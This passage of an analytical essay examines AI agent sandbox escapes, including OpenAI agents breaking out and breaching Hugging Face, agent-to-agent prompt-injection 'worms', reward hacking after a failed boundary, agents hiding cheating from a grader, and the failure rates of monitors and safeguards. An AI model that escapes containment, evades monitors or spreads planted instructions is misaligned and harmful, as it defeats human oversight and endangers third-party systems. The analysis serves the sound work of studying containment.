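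A limit on access also depends on the software that enforces it. Defenders have an advantage here because they choose that software and can keep it small enough to check. In 2009, researchers in Australia proved mathematically that the code of seL4, a kernel with about 8,700 lines of C, does what its specification says. The work took about 20 person-years. The proof assumed that the hardware worked correctly, and it did not rule out covert timing channels. Firecracker, which is small for virtual machine software, has nearly six times as many lines and also relies on the much larger Linux kernel. Trail of Bits, as quoted by Schneier, found that even an innocuous feature such as a display gives an agent more to attack.

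A proven kernel would not have stopped the attack on Hugging Face if OpenAI's network rules had still let agents contact the package service.

### Green's assessment and the current dispute

Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, addressed this question in September 2026, describing himself as mostly refereeing other people's arguments. His account of the incidents partly supports each side.

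Some of what Green describes is ordinary carelessness. He criticizes OpenAI for rebuilding the package service in July without fixing a Linux kernel flaw that had been public for weeks. Any company that runs servers knows to install such fixes. But he also stresses that the agents combined several previously unknown flaws and kept getting out after OpenAI was on the alert. In late September, OpenAI paused further reinforcement learning on its latest internal model after an agent reached an outside chatbot.

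Green warns that separately sandboxed agents can pass harmful instructions to one another. In the passage Willison quotes, Green calls this "the two halves of a worm". A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to the next. Here, one half is text that takes over an agent, and the other is an agent that passes the text on. OpenAI's alignment researchers have shown in tests that models will spread such instructions, though Green says nobody has seen this happen outside tests. Sandboxing each agent wouldn't prevent it, because people want their agents to exchange email and share documents.

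Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, describe the wider dispute as one between the cybersecurity and AI safety communities, and look for a middle ground. They report that AI safety researchers have largely treated the incidents as an alignment crisis that will get worse as agents learn to reason covertly, while cybersecurity specialists such as Ptacek see them as a problem of weak sandboxes. They list further cases that came to light in September, in which OpenAI's agents used an old wiki to communicate and attacked a public software repository.

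OpenAI has moved toward the alignment view. It says in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first understood the attack mainly as a security issue, but now attributes it to models that resorted to misaligned strategies on hard tasks. Mowshowitz (2026), however, complained in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* that OpenAI's August report still treated the problem as "mostly prosaic" and included almost none of the models' own reasoning.

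The August report contains evidence that isolation and alignment affect each other. OpenAI found that during one of the training runs behind the research model, agents became increasingly likely to probe parts of their environment unrelated to the task. One agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, but the boundary around the original failed, and the agent copied the software and was rewarded. Training then made similar behavior more likely. A weak sandbox during training can therefore let an agent out once and also teach the model to look for a way out of later environments. A company that improves its training sandboxes may get better-behaved models as well as fewer escapes.

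OpenAI's attempts to fix its isolation give the best evidence on whether better engineering would be enough. In October, the company had its strongest models attack its new training environment, designed to work offline. According to OpenAI, the models escaped from hardened virtual machines, found new paths to the internet, and communicated between tasks that were supposed to be isolated. This was a deliberate search for weaknesses, and OpenAI resumed frontier training with stronger defenses afterwards. Still, the designers knew what had gone wrong in July, and their own models got past the new boundaries within months. In November, the company said the Hugging Face incident had shown that isolated environments alone could not contain highly capable models, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports.

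The two sides can agree on most of the immediate work, such as removing shared services and installing fixes promptly. They disagree about whether isolation can keep up as models improve. It could if defenders can use each new model to find and repair flaws before another model exploits them, which is more plausible for a small boundary with few functions than for a research network with many services. But to use a new model, defenders must first run it inside a boundary that they have checked only with older models.

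### OpenAI's tests with hindsight

Isolation was almost the only protection in OpenAI's July tests, so the company later examined what its other safeguards would have done. It found that attacks on outside systems fell a hundredfold when models ran with a product's harness and instructions. OpenAI's report attributes this drop to ChatGPT's harness in one passage and to Codex's in another, without giving the underlying rates in either. In Anthropic's Siren tests, a few added sentences reduced how often models reached outside by a smaller factor, between 3 and 25.

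About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. The hundredfold reduction would have left about seven. Seven might still have been enough, since a single agent found the 14 sets of credentials. But the agents relied heavily on one another's discoveries, and seven would have had far fewer to share.

OpenAI also says that its classifiers for dangerous requests would have flagged the agents' work. This is less impressive because the assigned task was itself to build a working attack, so the classifiers would presumably have flagged even agents that did exactly what the testers wanted.

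OpenAI estimates that its current monitor would have raised an alarm more than a day before the Hugging Face breach, but that may not have been early enough to protect other victims. The agents had run commands in a customer's application on Modal about 44 hours before they first obtained internal data from Hugging Face's servers. An alarm 30 hours before the breach, for example, would have protected Hugging Face but come too late for that customer.

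The claim also benefits from hindsight. When OpenAI assessed the monitor, it already knew what the agents had done and had spent weeks learning to recognize that kind of behavior. It might find a different kind of attack harder to recognize. An alarm also helps only if somebody acts on it, and OpenAI's staff let the run continue after receiving one on June 27.

One good reason to expect monitoring to work for now is that models can reveal misconduct in their written reasoning. When OpenAI's agents tried to hide their cheating from an automatic grader, they were "highly explicit" about it in their reasoning. If future models learn to reason covertly, as many safety researchers expect, monitors will lose much of that evidence and have to rely more on the models' actions.

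### Error rates of safeguards in the model

Anthropic divides the risk of using an agent into how likely a failure is and how much damage a failure could do. Training and classifiers have steadily reduced the likelihood, while the possible damage has grown with models' abilities and access. In April 2026, the company judged the possible damage from Claude Mythos Preview too great for a general release. Anthropic considers safeguards in the model strong but never complete, because they influence what an agent tends to do without changing what it can do.

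The measured failure rates for Anthropic's safeguards vary widely:

| Safeguard | Test | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7's resistance to prompt injection | One attempt | About 0.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7's resistance to prompt injection | 100 attempts that adapted to its responses | 5–6% |
| Auto mode | Clearly dangerous commands | 11% |
| Auto mode | Real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 17% |

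The lowest figure describes an attacker who tries once and gives up.

These rates also bear on Green's worm. Suppose that each agent that follows a planted instruction passes it to *k* others, and that each of those follows it with probability *p*. The average number of agents that each one recruits is:

*R* = *k* × *p*

The instruction spreads if *R* is greater than 1. Each agent would have to pass it to more than 1,000 others if *p* is 0.1%, or to about 19 if *p* is 5.5%. But both rates are averages over many attacks, and whoever started a worm would choose a text that had already worked. Since a text that works on one copy of a model tends to work on other copies, *p* could be close to 1, and passing it to two others might be enough. Limiting how many agents each agent can write to would therefore be a more dependable defense than a low average rate.

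For escapes, safeguards in the model are valuable mainly in combination with a boundary. Let *a* be the probability that an agent tries to get out during a run, *f* the probability that the boundary fails when an agent attacks it, and *m* the probability that monitoring doesn't stop the agent in time. The expected number of escapes in *N* runs is:

*N* × *a* × *f* × *m*

Suppose agents try to escape in 10% of runs, the boundary fails 1% of the time, and nobody is monitoring, so *m* is 1. Then 10,000 runs produce ten escapes. Instructions that make attempts 100 times rarer reduce this to one escape per 100,000 runs. Engineers would have to make the boundary fail 100 times less often to get the same result through isolation alone, which is likely to cost far more than a better prompt. Adding a monitor that stops nine out of ten of the remaining escapes would reduce the rate to one per million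 runs.

The weakness of this calculation is that its factors can change together. A successful prompt injection can raise *a* from almost 0 to nearly 1. A more capable model is better at defeating the boundary and may also be better at avoiding the monitor. In a test like SandboxEscapeBench, the tester tells the model to escape, so *a* is close to 1 by design and good instructions provide no protection. Isolation has to be strong enough by itself in those tests, even if it can be weaker in a product.

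### METR's review of Anthropic's safety claim

In October 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training.

METR called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led METR to believe that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Published results like those OpenAI gives for its own monitor may therefore make the monitoring look better than it is. METR's access makes its criticism more credible than that of people who have read only the public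 documents, although outsiders can't check the withheld examples.

The review is consistent with the incidents, in which Claude broke into real organizations' systems in seven test runs. Causing a catastrophe is much harder than breaking into a company, so a model that can get past a poorly configured sandbox may still be unable to do catastrophic damage once it is out.

If METR is right, the main reason to think the risk is low is that models have limited ability, but developers intend each new model to be more capable than the last. Siren suggests that the newer models Anthropic has tested since July, including Mythos 5.2, are less inclined to misuse what they find outside a sandbox, but that doesn't replace the reassurance that limited ability provided.
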